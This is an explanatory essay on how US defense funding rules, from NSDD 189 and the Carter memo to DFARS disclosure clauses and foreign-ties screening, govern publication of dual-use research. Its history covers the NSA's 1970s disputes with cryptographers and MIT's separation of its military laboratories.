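# How defense research consortia shape the safety norms of dual-use AI work

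## Who funds military AI research and who controls its publication

A defense research consortium is a group of universities, companies and government laboratories that does research for a military sponsor under shared terms. In the United States the sponsor is usually the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), now called the Department of War. It funds research through the Army, Navy and Air Force and through agencies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Artificial intelligence has been a priority for years. *DoD's Research Security and S&T Protection Efforts to Counter Foreign Influence* (Gardner, 2021), a slide deck from the Pentagon office that protects military science, listed it among eleven fields for modernization, along with hypersonics and biotechnology.

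Much of this research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, or can both protect and harm. A program that finds software flaws, for instance, helps both the people who repair the software and the people who attack it. The terms of military funding therefore shape safety norms, the shared expectations about what researchers may publish, who must review their work first, and what tests or limits a system must meet. The US rules on publication are decades old, fairly detailed and, as written, generous to researchers.

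If the Pentagon pays a team to write a paper on how to make an image-recognition system mistake one kind of vehicle for another, who may stop the team from publishing it depends on the kind of award, the budget line behind it, where the team works, and the terms its employer signed before the research began. The paper's content matters rather little.

### Awards and the organizations that receive them

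The Pentagon pays for research through four main kinds of award. A grant supports research for a public purpose, and the recipient mostly works without the sponsor's involvement. A cooperative agreement is similar, except that the sponsor's staff take a substantial part in planning and doing the research. Under a contract, the government buys research or a product for its own use, and the federal procurement rules apply in full. An "other transaction" is a negotiated agreement that is exempt from most of those rules, which attracts companies that avoid ordinary government contracting.

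DARPA tells applicants that it mainly uses cooperative agreements rather than grants. Applicants may argue their case in the proposal, but DARPA reserves for the government the sole right to choose the award type and to decide whether a project counts as "fundamental research", the status on which freedom to publish depends.

The standard terms of a contract normally require approval before release, while those of a grant normally do not. The parties to an other transaction can set their own terms, and sometimes they include the contract rule. For example, Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* reproduces the standard disclosure clause almost word for word, with an "Agreement Officer" in place of the contracting officer.

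The organizations that do the research also differ. Universities depend on publishing and employ many foreign students. Companies often have their own commercial reasons to keep results private. Contractor laboratories fall between the two. A university or nonprofit runs them, mainly for government sponsors. Some are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and others are university affiliated research centers (UARCs).

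The Pentagon's budget categories roughly track this division. Category 6.1 is basic research, 6.2 is applied research and 6.3 is advanced technology development, with later categories running up to 6.7, for systems already in operation. According to the *Guide to FY2019 DOD Research Funding* (2018), universities received about 60% of the money for 6.1, 10% for 6.2 and 5% for 6.3. Even the two smaller shares included funding for UARCs and similar bodies, which are equipped to handle deadlines, classification and reporting that an ordinary department would struggle with. The figures are old, but they show that academic freedom to publish is mostly at stake in basic research.

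A consortium can put all of these organizations under one award. One member, the prime recipient, often signs with the government and passes terms down to the rest, so a professor may work under conditions that a company negotiated.

### Directive 189 and the Carter memo

The basic US rule is National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985 after several years of conflict over Soviet access to American science. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied scientific or engineering work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely with one another. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

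This test is based on what researchers usually do with a certain kind of result, not on the possible consequences of a particular result.

Under the policy, the products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies must use classification. Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it makes an award, and must periodically review its awards for the same purpose. No one may place any other restriction on unclassified fundamental research, except as US statutes provide. Researchers therefore have strong but incomplete protection against a sponsor who is uneasy about publication, because the periodic review allows an agency to classify work already under way.

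Directive 189 left officials to work out which Pentagon projects it covered. The clearest answer came in the Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010), a memo that Ashton Carter signed as under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics. It repeated and extended a memo of June 2008, and both drew on a definition from the 1980s that ties fundamental status to the budget:

| Work | Default status | What can hold back a paper |
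|---|---|---|
| 6.1, at a university or a company | Fundamental | Classification, or a control that law requires |
| 6.2, on a university campus | Fundamental, with a rare exception | The same, or a restriction in the award under that exception |
| 6.2, elsewhere | Outside the definition | The terms of the award |
| 6.3 and above | Outside the definition, but officials may leave it unrestricted | The terms of the award |

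Content matters to the definition only in the exception for campus work. The exception applies where a 6.2 project is highly likely to disclose the performance characteristics of military systems, or manufacturing technologies "unique and critical to defense", and the parties have recorded the restrictions in the award. Carter expected such cases to be rare. He told the heads of the military departments and defense agencies to review controls on campus research "without further delegation" and to confirm that a statute, regulation or executive order required them. Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, thought the memo might help to discourage habitual secrecy in military-funded research.

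Directive 189 allows exceptions to openness only where statutes provide for them, but the 2008 and 2010 memos also allow exceptions required by regulations or executive orders. On the memos' reading, an administration could create new controls on unclassified research without new legislation from Congress, because the executive branch writes both regulations and executive orders.

Under the memo, program managers must identify fundamental research before they publish a call for proposals, and the call should state what applicants can expect. Any limit on publication, and any security review, must appear in the terms of the award and match the call. In principle, then, a sponsor who dislikes a finished manuscript cannot add a new condition. Program managers must still monitor whether the character of the research changes during the project and take "appropriate action" if it does, which could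 mean many things.

The memo also covers mixed projects. A university can hold a subcontract for fundamental research under a heavily restricted prime contract. If the prime contractor and the university have scoped the work as fundamental and the Pentagon component certifies it, the prime contract's restrictions must not flow down to the subcontract. DARPA's instructions to applicants also allow for the reverse, in which the main project is fundamental and one partner's share is not. The applicant has to explain which parts are which. Members of a consortium can therefore work on the same program under different publication rules.

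Under its current policy, DARPA promises that fundamental research awards will be free from publication restrictions, export controls and citizenship requirements, with Carter's exceptions. DARPA can still select a proposal that falls outside the definition of fundamental research, but it will then either work with the applicant to change the project so that it qualifies or ask the applicant to accept restrictions. They negotiate this before any results exist, when the applicant wants the money and may find it hard to predict which future papers the restrictions will affect.

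### The disclosure clause

For work outside the protected categories, control over papers usually comes from a single contract clause, DFARS's *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016). DFARS is the Pentagon's supplement to the federal procurement rules. Under the clause a contractor may not release any unclassified information, in any medium, about any part of the contract or any related program, unless one of three conditions holds:

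- the contracting officer has given written approval in advance
- the information is already public
- the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, and it involves no "covered defense information", roughly the sensitive but unclassified material that the Pentagon requires contractors to protect

A contractor seeking approval to release information must ask the contracting officer at least ten business days before the planned release, naming the information, the medium and the purpose. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's reply and lists no grounds for refusal. Subcontracts include a similar clause, and subcontractors send their requests through the prime contractor. A university partner in a company-led project may therefore have to wait for both the company and the officer to act before it can submit a paper to a conference.

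The exception for fundamental research took its present form only after the memos, when the Department of Defense (2013) amended the clause to carry out the under secretary's guidance. For about three years, the standard contract text did not fully match Carter's policy. The amended exception still requires a written determination, so a project can look entirely academic and remain under the approval rule because nobody obtained one.

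Universities carefully distinguish between a sponsor who may *review* a paper and one who must *approve* it. The contract checklist at Louisiana Tech University (2019) accepts sponsor review, including a reasonable check for patentable ideas or the sponsor's own proprietary information. If the sponsor has a right to approve or disapprove publication, the project loses its fundamental research exclusion, the status that keeps its results outside export controls. According to Virginia Tech's *Guidance on Fundamental Research*, the university may then need a technology control plan, export control training for everyone on the project, and security measures to keep the results from unauthorized people. An approval clause can therefore restrict who may work in the laboratory as well as which results may leave it. The Carter memo also tells the sponsor's officials not to manage fundamental research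 in ways that introduce publication restrictions or export controls.

### Markings on unclassified work

Classification is the only control that Directive 189 names, but a lot of unclassified defense research is still not public. Two labeling systems account for most of these restrictions, and the Department of Defense's *Science and Technology (S&T) Program Protection Maintaining Technology Advantage (MTA)*, an official guide to the rules, summarizes both.

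Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is material that is not secret but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holder to protect. The Pentagon's instruction on CUI dates from March 2020 and rests on an executive order, which makes the wider wording of the Carter memo relevant. Contractors who hold such information must meet cybersecurity standards and report a cyber incident within 72 hours. The disclosure clause treats fundamental research and covered defense information as mutually exclusive, so if a project is judged to involve such information, its researchers need permission to publish.

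Distribution statements are labels that specify who may receive a technical document. Statement A allows public release, while Statements B to F restrict a document to narrower audiences, such as government agencies and their contractors, or Pentagon components alone. The Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022), for example, carries Statement A on its pages, along with the number of the case in which security reviewers cleared it.

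The Pentagon has also moved to make more of its fundamental research public. In 2024 it proposed a rule requiring contractors to deposit peer-reviewed manuscripts from this research in official repositories. The Association of American Universities and two other university groups supported the aim, but asked for language confirming that researchers could withhold the underlying data to protect national security, controlled unclassified information, trade secrets or personal information (AAU, 2024).

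### Screening researchers for foreign ties

A second set of rules covers the researchers rather than their papers. In January 2021 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, directed research agencies to collect more information about the foreign connections of the researchers they fund. Since June 2023 the Pentagon has required a security review of every fundamental research proposal that it selects on technical merit.

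Nair (2023), in *Policy for Risk-Based Security Reviews of Fundamental Research*, set out the procedure as director of the Pentagon's basic research office. The agency first confirms that the proposal really is fundamental research. It reads the disclosures of the "covered individuals", those who contribute significantly to the design or execution of the project, and checks them against public information. It then compares what it finds with a decision matrix, a table that sorts foreign connections by seriousness under four headings:

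- participation in foreign talent recruitment programs
- funding from a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea)
- patents on US-funded work that the researcher filed abroad first
- ties to organizations on government lists

If the agency finds a problem, it prefers to mitigate it. It might require training or more frequent reports, ask the university to replace a team member, or ask a researcher to resign from an outside position. It should refuse the award only if mitigation is impossible or the law requires refusal, and it must give the institution its reasons in writing. The institution can challenge the decision, and the office of the under secretary for research and engineering mediates.

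The review continues after the award. DARPA requires an institution to report within five business days if it learns that someone on the project is in a malign talent program or has other ties described in the matrix. New team members in key roles need a new review and the agency's approval.

These rules became stricter in January 2026, when the Pentagon announced a new memorandum. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) reported that the memorandum tightened limits on work with certain foreign entities. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, it bars fundamental research awards to companies on the US list of Chinese military companies. It also sets up a shared repository of risk reviews, adds annual spot checks and calls for automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable".

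A new matrix followed in March. The 2023 version did not prohibit ties to listed organizations; it called for mitigation of a recent affiliation, and for rejection only if mitigation failed. Under the matrix from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon may not fund a project that involves active collaboration with an organization on any of thirteen lists, or with its employees. An assistant secretary can waive, case by case, the part of this ban that comes from the 2026 defense authorization act. The 2023 matrix "suggested" mitigation if a co-author had participated in a problematic talent program. The new one requires mitigation if a co-author from the past five years took part in a malign program or has an affiliation with a listed organization. It also states that co-authorship is no basis for rejecting a proposal, and that international collaboration outside the listed factors needs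 no mitigation.

Congress imposed many of these requirements, which AAU traces through successive defense authorization acts. The acts also added some protections for researchers, including notice to a person under suspicion and an appeals procedure. The screening covers university-run contractor laboratories as well as ordinary departments, but not laboratories that the government owns and operates.

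The screening creates no power to block publication of the vehicle paper, but some names on its author list will count against the researchers when they next apply for funding. Researchers may well respond by avoiding collaborations that the matrix would have allowed, although the rules don't show how often that happens.

### Whether the rules ask about harm

The same vehicle paper could face different publication rules depending on who wrote it and how the work was funded. A university group with a 6.1 grant could publish it without approval. So could a university group working on campus with 6.2 money, unless its award records an exception. Engineers at a company with a 6.3 contract would need written permission to show even a slide, unless an official had chosen to leave their project unrestricted.

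Funding category, place of work and secrecy almost entirely determine who controls the publication of military AI research. The Pentagon recognizes the importance of funding category, and as Gardner noted, a 2020 instruction requires officials to check that each research program has the appropriate one before they approve it.

There is a reasonable case for sorting research by budget category. The categories are easy to apply, researchers know which rules apply before they start, and basic research is usually a long way from a weapon. Nair argued that the Pentagon needs radical ideas, that these come from people who take part in global scientific exchange, and that the Pentagon engages in open science only when the benefit outweighs the risk. However, this approach uses the budget category as a proxy for risk. That seems less safe for AI than for, say, materials science, because an AI paper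 on a new method often comes with code that anyone can run.

A few publication controls do depend on the content of the research. An official who classifies a document must judge that its disclosure would damage national security. The exception for 6.2 research concerns military performance and critical manufacturing. The government can also classify an invention after the Patent Office flags the application, according to Appler's *Balancing Research Security with Delivering New Capabilities at Speed*. All of these tests concern national security or military advantage, and none was designed for a result that a criminal could misuse or a system that might fail dangerously in civilian use.

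The Pentagon's 2021 Science and Technology Protection Guide is written for managers of early research and is meant to protect Pentagon-sponsored programs from unauthorized disclosure. According to Gardner, managers use it to identify critical technologies, rank the threats and vulnerabilities around them, and choose countermeasures before they call for proposals. A companion risk assessment scores the technology, the individual, the institution and foreign intentions. The technology score could in principle cover how dangerous a result might be, but Gardner said the scoring was meant to judge the risk of making an award to, or collaborating with, a particular organization. As described, neither the guide nor the assessment requires managers to estimate how much harm a published result could do, to whom, or how easily. The safety frameworks of frontier AI companies, by contrast, tie safeguards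 to a model's dangerous capabilities.

The 2022 guidebook has the same focus. Its list of threats begins with adversaries who gain access to research in order to erode American technical, economic or military advantage. It also covers systems that malfunction, but mainly those that an enemy has tampered with.

Appler gives the example of a Duke University laboratory that, in 2006, used Air Force money to develop and publish a prototype "invisibility cloak" that hid objects from microwave detection. A doctoral student in the laboratory allegedly sent research information to a Chinese group, then returned to China and founded a company that the US government later placed on a trade blacklist. The FBI never charged the student. Appler presents the transfer to a competitor as the problem and treats the open publication of a device for evading detection as background.

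According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), closer scrutiny of unconventional weapons after the attacks of 2001 and the appearance of certain papers raised the question of whether publishing federally funded results could itself threaten national security. Directive 189 was federal policy at the time and still is. Under the directive, the remedy for dangerous unclassified fundamental research is classification, and an official has to recognize the danger before the paper is published.

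## Cryptographers and the National Security Agency, 1977 to 1985

Directive 189 came at the end of a long dispute over scientific secrecy, and some of the sharpest early quarrels were about codes. Until the mid-1970s, cryptography in the United States belonged almost entirely to the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own. President Truman created it in 1952 in a secret memorandum, and for about 25 years its directors gave no press interviews.

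In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography". Until then, sender and recipient had needed to share a secret key. The BBC's *Geeks v government* compares this to securing a message with a padlock after handing over the key. Diffie and Hellman proposed using two related keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it, so strangers can communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon turned the idea into a working system, RSA.

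The work was dual-use in the civilian and military sense. A bank could use it to protect transfers, and a foreign army could use it to hide orders from the NSA. The work was hard to classify because the researchers had used no classified information. A 1978 executive order barred officials from classifying such private research unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The disputes therefore arose over export law, patents and research grants.

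### The letter to the IEEE

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University that included several papers on cryptography. Meyer warned that the authors and the IEEE might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The act's regulations, known as ITAR, treat cryptographic equipment as munitions and also cover related technical data, so presenting or publishing a paper could count as an unlicensed export. Meyer signed as an IEEE member and gave only a home address, but he turned out to be an NSA employee, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*.

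The IEEE went ahead. According to a Cornell professor cited by Pierce (1984) in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university might not pay for his defense as it would for a professor's. Hellman presented his students' work himself, and the government took no action. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in a 1978 study, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

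The legal threat was weaker than it looked. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that ITAR was unconstitutional insofar as it required official permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas developed in the private sector, a "prior restraint" on speech. The opinion was not binding, and lawyers at the NSA and the Pentagon disagreed with it. The department never published it, and a House subcommittee put it on the public record only in February 1980. For almost two years, researchers had no way of knowing that Justice Department lawyers doubted the rule.

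### Two secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the agency more power over anyone who wanted a patent. The Patent Office screens every application and shows the sensitive ones to defense agencies. If an agency head believes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to discuss the invention. Of 107,409 applications in fiscal 1979, the office showed 4,829 to defense agencies and issued 243 orders, according to figures patent officials gave in hearings published as the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981). In 200 of those 243 cases, the application already carried classification markings, so the order may have surprised the inventor in the other 43.

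George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on April 21, 1978. He had invented an encryption device with support from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research, and a foundation linked to the university had applied for a patent. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he violated the order, which included no reason or end date. Davida later told Congress that a university cannot keep such secrets. He said he first heard of the order by telephone while students waited to see him, and that the department secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. He was still expected to name the people who had it.

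The chancellor protested, newspapers across the country covered the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, wrote on behalf of the patent's owner that formal remedies existed but that the university's own efforts had succeeded without them.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error. A middle manager had requested it for material that was already in the open literature. Inman added that if Davida had published in a journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Davida's decision to seek a patent exposed him to the order, so the order is little evidence of how dangerous the device was.

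The second order, issued at about the same time, covered a voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had invented. The device cost about $100. According to Time, the NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and they had refused both. NSA staff disagreed about the device, according to the agency's internal history of the period, which is quoted in a comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*. LWN's *Security quote of the week* (2021) reports that the name of the history's author is still classified. The research directorate and the directorate responsible for protecting American communications both opposed keeping the invention secret. Howard Rosenblum, who headed the second of these, pointed out that many unclassified systems already used the same radio technique.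 The operations directorate thought the invention potentially dangerous, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

The Patent Office lifted that order in October 1978, again after much publicity. The Army rejected the inventors' claim for $2.5 million in damages, saying the office had never withheld their patent. Inman said the affair had probably helped the inventors sell scramblers.

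He also changed the procedure so that a board of senior staff had to agree before the agency requested an order. By March 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. The House Committee on Government Operations welcomed the change in its report on the hearings, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), but refused to excuse the Davida order as a well-meant mistake, because the law makes the head of the agency responsible.

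### Who would fund Leonard Adleman

Grants gave the NSA a way to influence research before there was anything to publish. When the question arose in 1975 whether only the NSA had authority to fund cryptography, NSF's lawyers found no basis for the idea. Two NSA officials nevertheless visited NSF in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control. NSF agreed only to send the NSA proposals for technical comment. One of the officials, Cecil Corry, later wrote to thank NSF for agreeing to consider "the security implications" of grants. John Pasta, the NSF division director, told his superiors that he had not agreed to that. The NSA could review proposals as any other expert could, and applicants could ask to see its reviews.

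To prevent trouble, NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested in September 1978 that the NSA start its own small program of unclassified university research, worth perhaps $2 million to $3 million. But in August 1980 an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal, because of an "interagency matter". Inman called the next day to explain that the NSA itself wanted to pay for the work.

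Adleman had applied to NSF and did not want the NSA's money. He asked what would happen if the NSA decided to classify his results and he refused. Rivest, whose proposal had also interested the NSA, objected that Adleman was studying what makes a computation hard or easy, a basic question in computer science. Inman had written to NSF that the probable results of both proposals would harm national security if published.

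NSF funded Adleman in December 1980 on the condition that he report any result that might need classification, let NSF review it first, and delay publication for up to 60 days. MIT thought this wording conflicted with its own policy and was unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and other experts at the same time. MIT negotiated different terms for Rivest, whose grant followed in September 1981. The NSA's own program made its first award in fiscal 1982.

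### What the agency feared to lose

Inman set out the agency's case in a public speech in January 1979. He argued that academic work might reproduce the NSA's methods of breaking codes and so prompt foreign governments to improve their own codes. It might also expose principles behind American equipment. Wallerstein explains that this second danger was serious because the government keeps code machines for decades, and a theoretical advance could shorten the life of all of them at once. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

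The agency could cite a strong record. Pierce recounts that its Army and Navy predecessors read Japanese messages before the battle of Midway, and that the agency deciphered the Soviet negotiating position during the 1972 arms talks. Such successes are fragile because a government that learns its messages are being read can change its codes.

Inman admitted that nothing academics had produced so far was new to the NSA, but his staff worried about where "these same bright minds" might be in ten years. He said that halting private research would be a disservice to everyone. Any limit on publication, he said, should cover only a central core of information, with the burden of proof on the government, review by a court, and compensation for those who lost money. He still wanted more power than he had, and his model was the Atomic Energy Act, under which private work on nuclear weapons is secret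 from the moment it is created. His attempt to get a similar law drafted for cryptography was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2014), *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s*.

Inman said that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the agency lost information because of American publications, but that he could not describe them in public, so outsiders could not check the claims of damage. Davida doubted that anyone could separate theory from application, because cheap microprocessors let a programmer turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher machine almost overnight.

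Secrecy also weakened security. American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer, over lines that criminals or foreign agents could tap. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, criticized a policy that assumed civilian cryptography and national security necessarily conflicted. The growing weakness of civilian networks might itself threaten the nation.

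### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman asked for a dialogue with universities, and the American Council on Education, an association of colleges, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. NSF paid for the group, which first met in March 1980. Werner Baum, Davida's chancellor at the time of the secrecy order, chaired it. The other eight members were the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz; Michael Heyman, soon to be chancellor at Berkeley; Jonathan Knight of the American Association of University Professors; Davida, representing the IEEE's Computer Society; and representatives of the IEEE itself and of three mathematics and computing societies.

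The members neither had nor sought security clearances. Schwartz proposed that they provisionally accept, on faith, that open cryptography could sometimes endanger the nation. In May they voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without deciding whether they wanted one. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few of them knew any cryptology and that some had consulted for the NSA. The House Committee on Government Operations was also uneasy, noting that as late as mid-September 1980 nobody had given the members the Justice Department's opinion on ITAR.

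The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the field needed and partly because researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. It also turned down a law that the NSA proposed, which would have made it a crime to publish certain papers without the agency's license. Its 1981 report recommended a trial of prepublication review on the following terms:

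- After consulting the technical societies, the NSA would say which research areas it wanted to see and invite authors to send manuscripts.
- An author would submit a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
- The agency would return it promptly, explaining any changes, deletions or delays it wanted as far as secrecy allowed.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
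- Authors and publishers could decline to take part, and could ignore the advice if they did.

Only Davida dissented, arguing that nobody could reliably distinguish basic research in cryptography from knowledge directly useful in real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

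### Whether voluntary review worked

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, about 46 papers had gone through the procedure. The NSA thought two of them affected national security, and in both cases it reached an agreement that satisfied everyone. Wallerstein does not describe the two papers or the terms of the agreements.

Pierce's account is hard to reconcile with Wallerstein's. Pierce says researchers "all but officially ignored" the scheme and the NSA responded by threatening to enforce stricter laws. Wallerstein's account seems more reliable on participation, because it gives a count and draws on briefings from Hellman and Rivest as well as the NSA's Rosenblum, whereas Pierce took the quoted phrase from a 1982 book on the agency. Wallerstein's count of 46 papers is high for a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. But some may have come from MIT, which was sending its papers anyway,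 so the count doesn't show that the scheme persuaded reluctant authors.

Voluntary review seems to have worked in its first year or so, helped by its narrow scope. Wallerstein lists three favorable conditions: there were only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another; the reviewing agency used cryptography itself and understood the papers; and problem papers were rare. The NSA's lack of any veto probably also helped. Inman had told Congress that no system would work unless the people it regulated agreed to it.

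But the trial was easy, because no author refused to cooperate in either of the two difficult cases. The NSA itself did not trust the arrangement to stop a "blockbuster", a paper containing a radical breakthrough. Authors submitted to the journal and the agency at the same time, so referees would already have such a paper when the NSA first read it.

The opposing view is that review failed because the knowledge spread anyway, and it did spread. Bomgardner writes in *Non-Secret Encryption*, written for the NSA's own history center, that the ideas in Diffie and Hellman's paper now underlie most everyday security protocols. In 2020 Diffie entered the Cryptologic Hall of Honor. By the late 1990s the agency was supporting looser export controls on cryptography, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). Inman later said that he should have worried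 less about harm to intelligence gathering and should have asked how soon the new systems would be available, as quoted in Sean's *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (2015).

This is an unfair verdict on voluntary review, though. Public-key cryptography and RSA were public before the study group first met, and the scheme was never meant to contain the whole field. The spread of cryptography counts much more heavily against the law that Inman first wanted. There is better evidence that review calmed a bitter quarrel than that it kept anything secret. Whether it protected the small core of secrets it was designed for depends on two papers that have not been described and on intelligence losses that the NSA could not discuss.

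### The Corson report and Directive 189

Wallerstein's account is an appendix to *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired the panel that wrote the report. By then the debate had expanded beyond cryptography to the fear that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring much technology, but found that very little of it came through universities and open publication.

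The panel recommended classifying the few things that need protection, guarding them well, and leaving everything else open. It argued that broad restrictions would be hard to enforce and would slow American scientists, whose lead depended on quick exchange and mutual criticism. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) later summarized the argument as a warning that a policy of "security through secrecy" would weaken American technology enough to damage security. The panel also wanted limits on the use of contract clauses to control scientific information.

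It did allow for a small gray area of sensitive but unclassified research, where a sponsor could see a manuscript when the publisher did and would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university kept the right to publish. This closely resembled the cryptographers' arrangement, although Wallerstein had warned that the conditions behind that arrangement did not hold in other fields, where the government would find it far harder to judge a single paper's possible effects.

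Three years later, President Reagan issued Directive 189, which adopted the preference for openness but left out the gray area. It made classification the main control and set up no general system for experts to review unclassified papers and suggest changes.

The exception for statutes, however, left in place both laws at issue in the cryptography disputes. The Arms Export Control Act continued to cover technical data, and the Patent Office still issues secrecy orders. At the end of fiscal 2020, 5,915 orders were in effect, according to a Federation of American Scientists count cited in a comment on Bruce Schneier's blog.

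## MIT and its military laboratories

While MIT was objecting to the government's conditions on Ronald Rivest's cryptography grant, it was also running a laboratory built for secret military research. It has reconciled open and secret research by keeping work on campus open and doing classified work elsewhere. This separation dates mostly from 1969 to 1973, when students and faculty argued over whether a university should be designing missile guidance.

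MIT's *In the Public Interest* (2002), a faculty committee's report on research secrecy, describes the university's Radiation Laboratory during World War II, whose name hid its work on radar. The laboratory began with 50 people and ended the war with nearly 4,000. The FBI investigated staff members before they received clearances, and they then had to sign secrecy agreements. After the war, the staff published much of what they had learned in 28 volumes, which a generation of engineers used as textbooks. Putting a secret government laboratory inside a university was a new idea, and it set the pattern for the following decades.

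### The protests and the Pounds Panel

By the late 1960s MIT ran two large military laboratories. The Instrumentation Laboratory in Cambridge, led by its founder, Charles Stark Draper, specialized in inertial guidance, which uses gyroscopes and similar instruments to track a vehicle's position without outside signals. Its engineers built guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's submarine-launched ballistic missiles. As many as 2,000 people worked there at its peak, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Draper Lab, Massachusetts*. Lincoln Laboratory, on an Air Force base in Lexington, Massachusetts, started in 1951 with work on an air defense system.

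Protests against the Vietnam War and nuclear research reached both laboratories, according to Draper, the nonprofit that the Instrumentation Laboratory later became. In 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a Review Panel on Special Laboratories, usually called the Pounds Panel after its chairman, William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school. Johnson asked the panel to weigh what the laboratories meant for MIT's main responsibility, education and research, and for MIT's "service to the nation", according to the American Institute of Physics's description of the panel's records.

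The panel wanted more civilian projects, closer links with teaching, fewer secrecy barriers and a standing committee to oversee the laboratories' work. It did not recommend giving up either laboratory.

Draper spoke to the panel several times and submitted a position paper. He wanted his laboratory to remain part of MIT and defended it by arguing that freedom of scientific research was integral to the university's mission, even though the laboratory depended on military secrecy. He retired as director in October 1969 after challenging a new MIT policy on war research (*M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, The Harvard Crimson, 1969).

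Time's *Universities* reports that the most militant protesters had little support on campus. The November Action Coalition, a loose group of Boston radicals, was threatening to demonstrate at the Instrumentation Laboratory. The faculty gave Johnson a standing ovation when he promised to call in the civil authorities if violence broke out, and the undergraduate senate backed him too. The laboratory still put heavy screens over its windows and kept lumber ready to bar the doors.

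Johnson nevertheless went further than the panel. In 1970 he announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, newly renamed the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, by July 1, 1973. The laboratory became an independent nonprofit on that date, while MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory.

### What the separation changed

After 1973 MIT was no longer responsible for designing missile guidance systems, but the work continued at Draper Laboratory. Wiltshire's 1980 Harvard Crimson article, *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, reported that nuclear guidance dominated the laboratory's priorities and that its ties with MIT had survived. A souvenir history from Draper Laboratory (2019) lists the Navy's missile program beside Apollo among the laboratory's successes. The laboratory took on a wider range of work after the Cold War, and by 1999 it had 1,158 employees and revenues of $231.7 million,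 according to the company profile *The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, Inc*.

Weapons work therefore continued, but off MIT's books. The laboratory's address was still in Technology Square, next to the campus. In 2002, thirty years after the separation, the MIT committee recommended strengthening the relationship with Draper Laboratory so that professors who needed classified material could use it there. By then, the laboratory's main practical value to the university was as a secure building close to campus.

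Lincoln was probably easier for MIT to defend because it had begun with air defense and was some distance from the students. MIT kept it and so still managed a large military laboratory, but the university now had a clear rule about what belonged there. MIT News described the policy since the late 1960s as keeping classified research off the main campus as much as possible and confining it to Lincoln.

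Protesters who objected to MIT's part in weapons research got some of what they wanted, but those who objected to the research itself got very little.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress was also uneasy about military money in universities. In November 1969 it passed the Mansfield Amendment, named for Senator Mike Mansfield, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation", as quoted on The Portal Wiki. The strict version lasted one fiscal year. The next year's act required only that the research have a potential relationship to a military function in the opinion of the secretary of defense.

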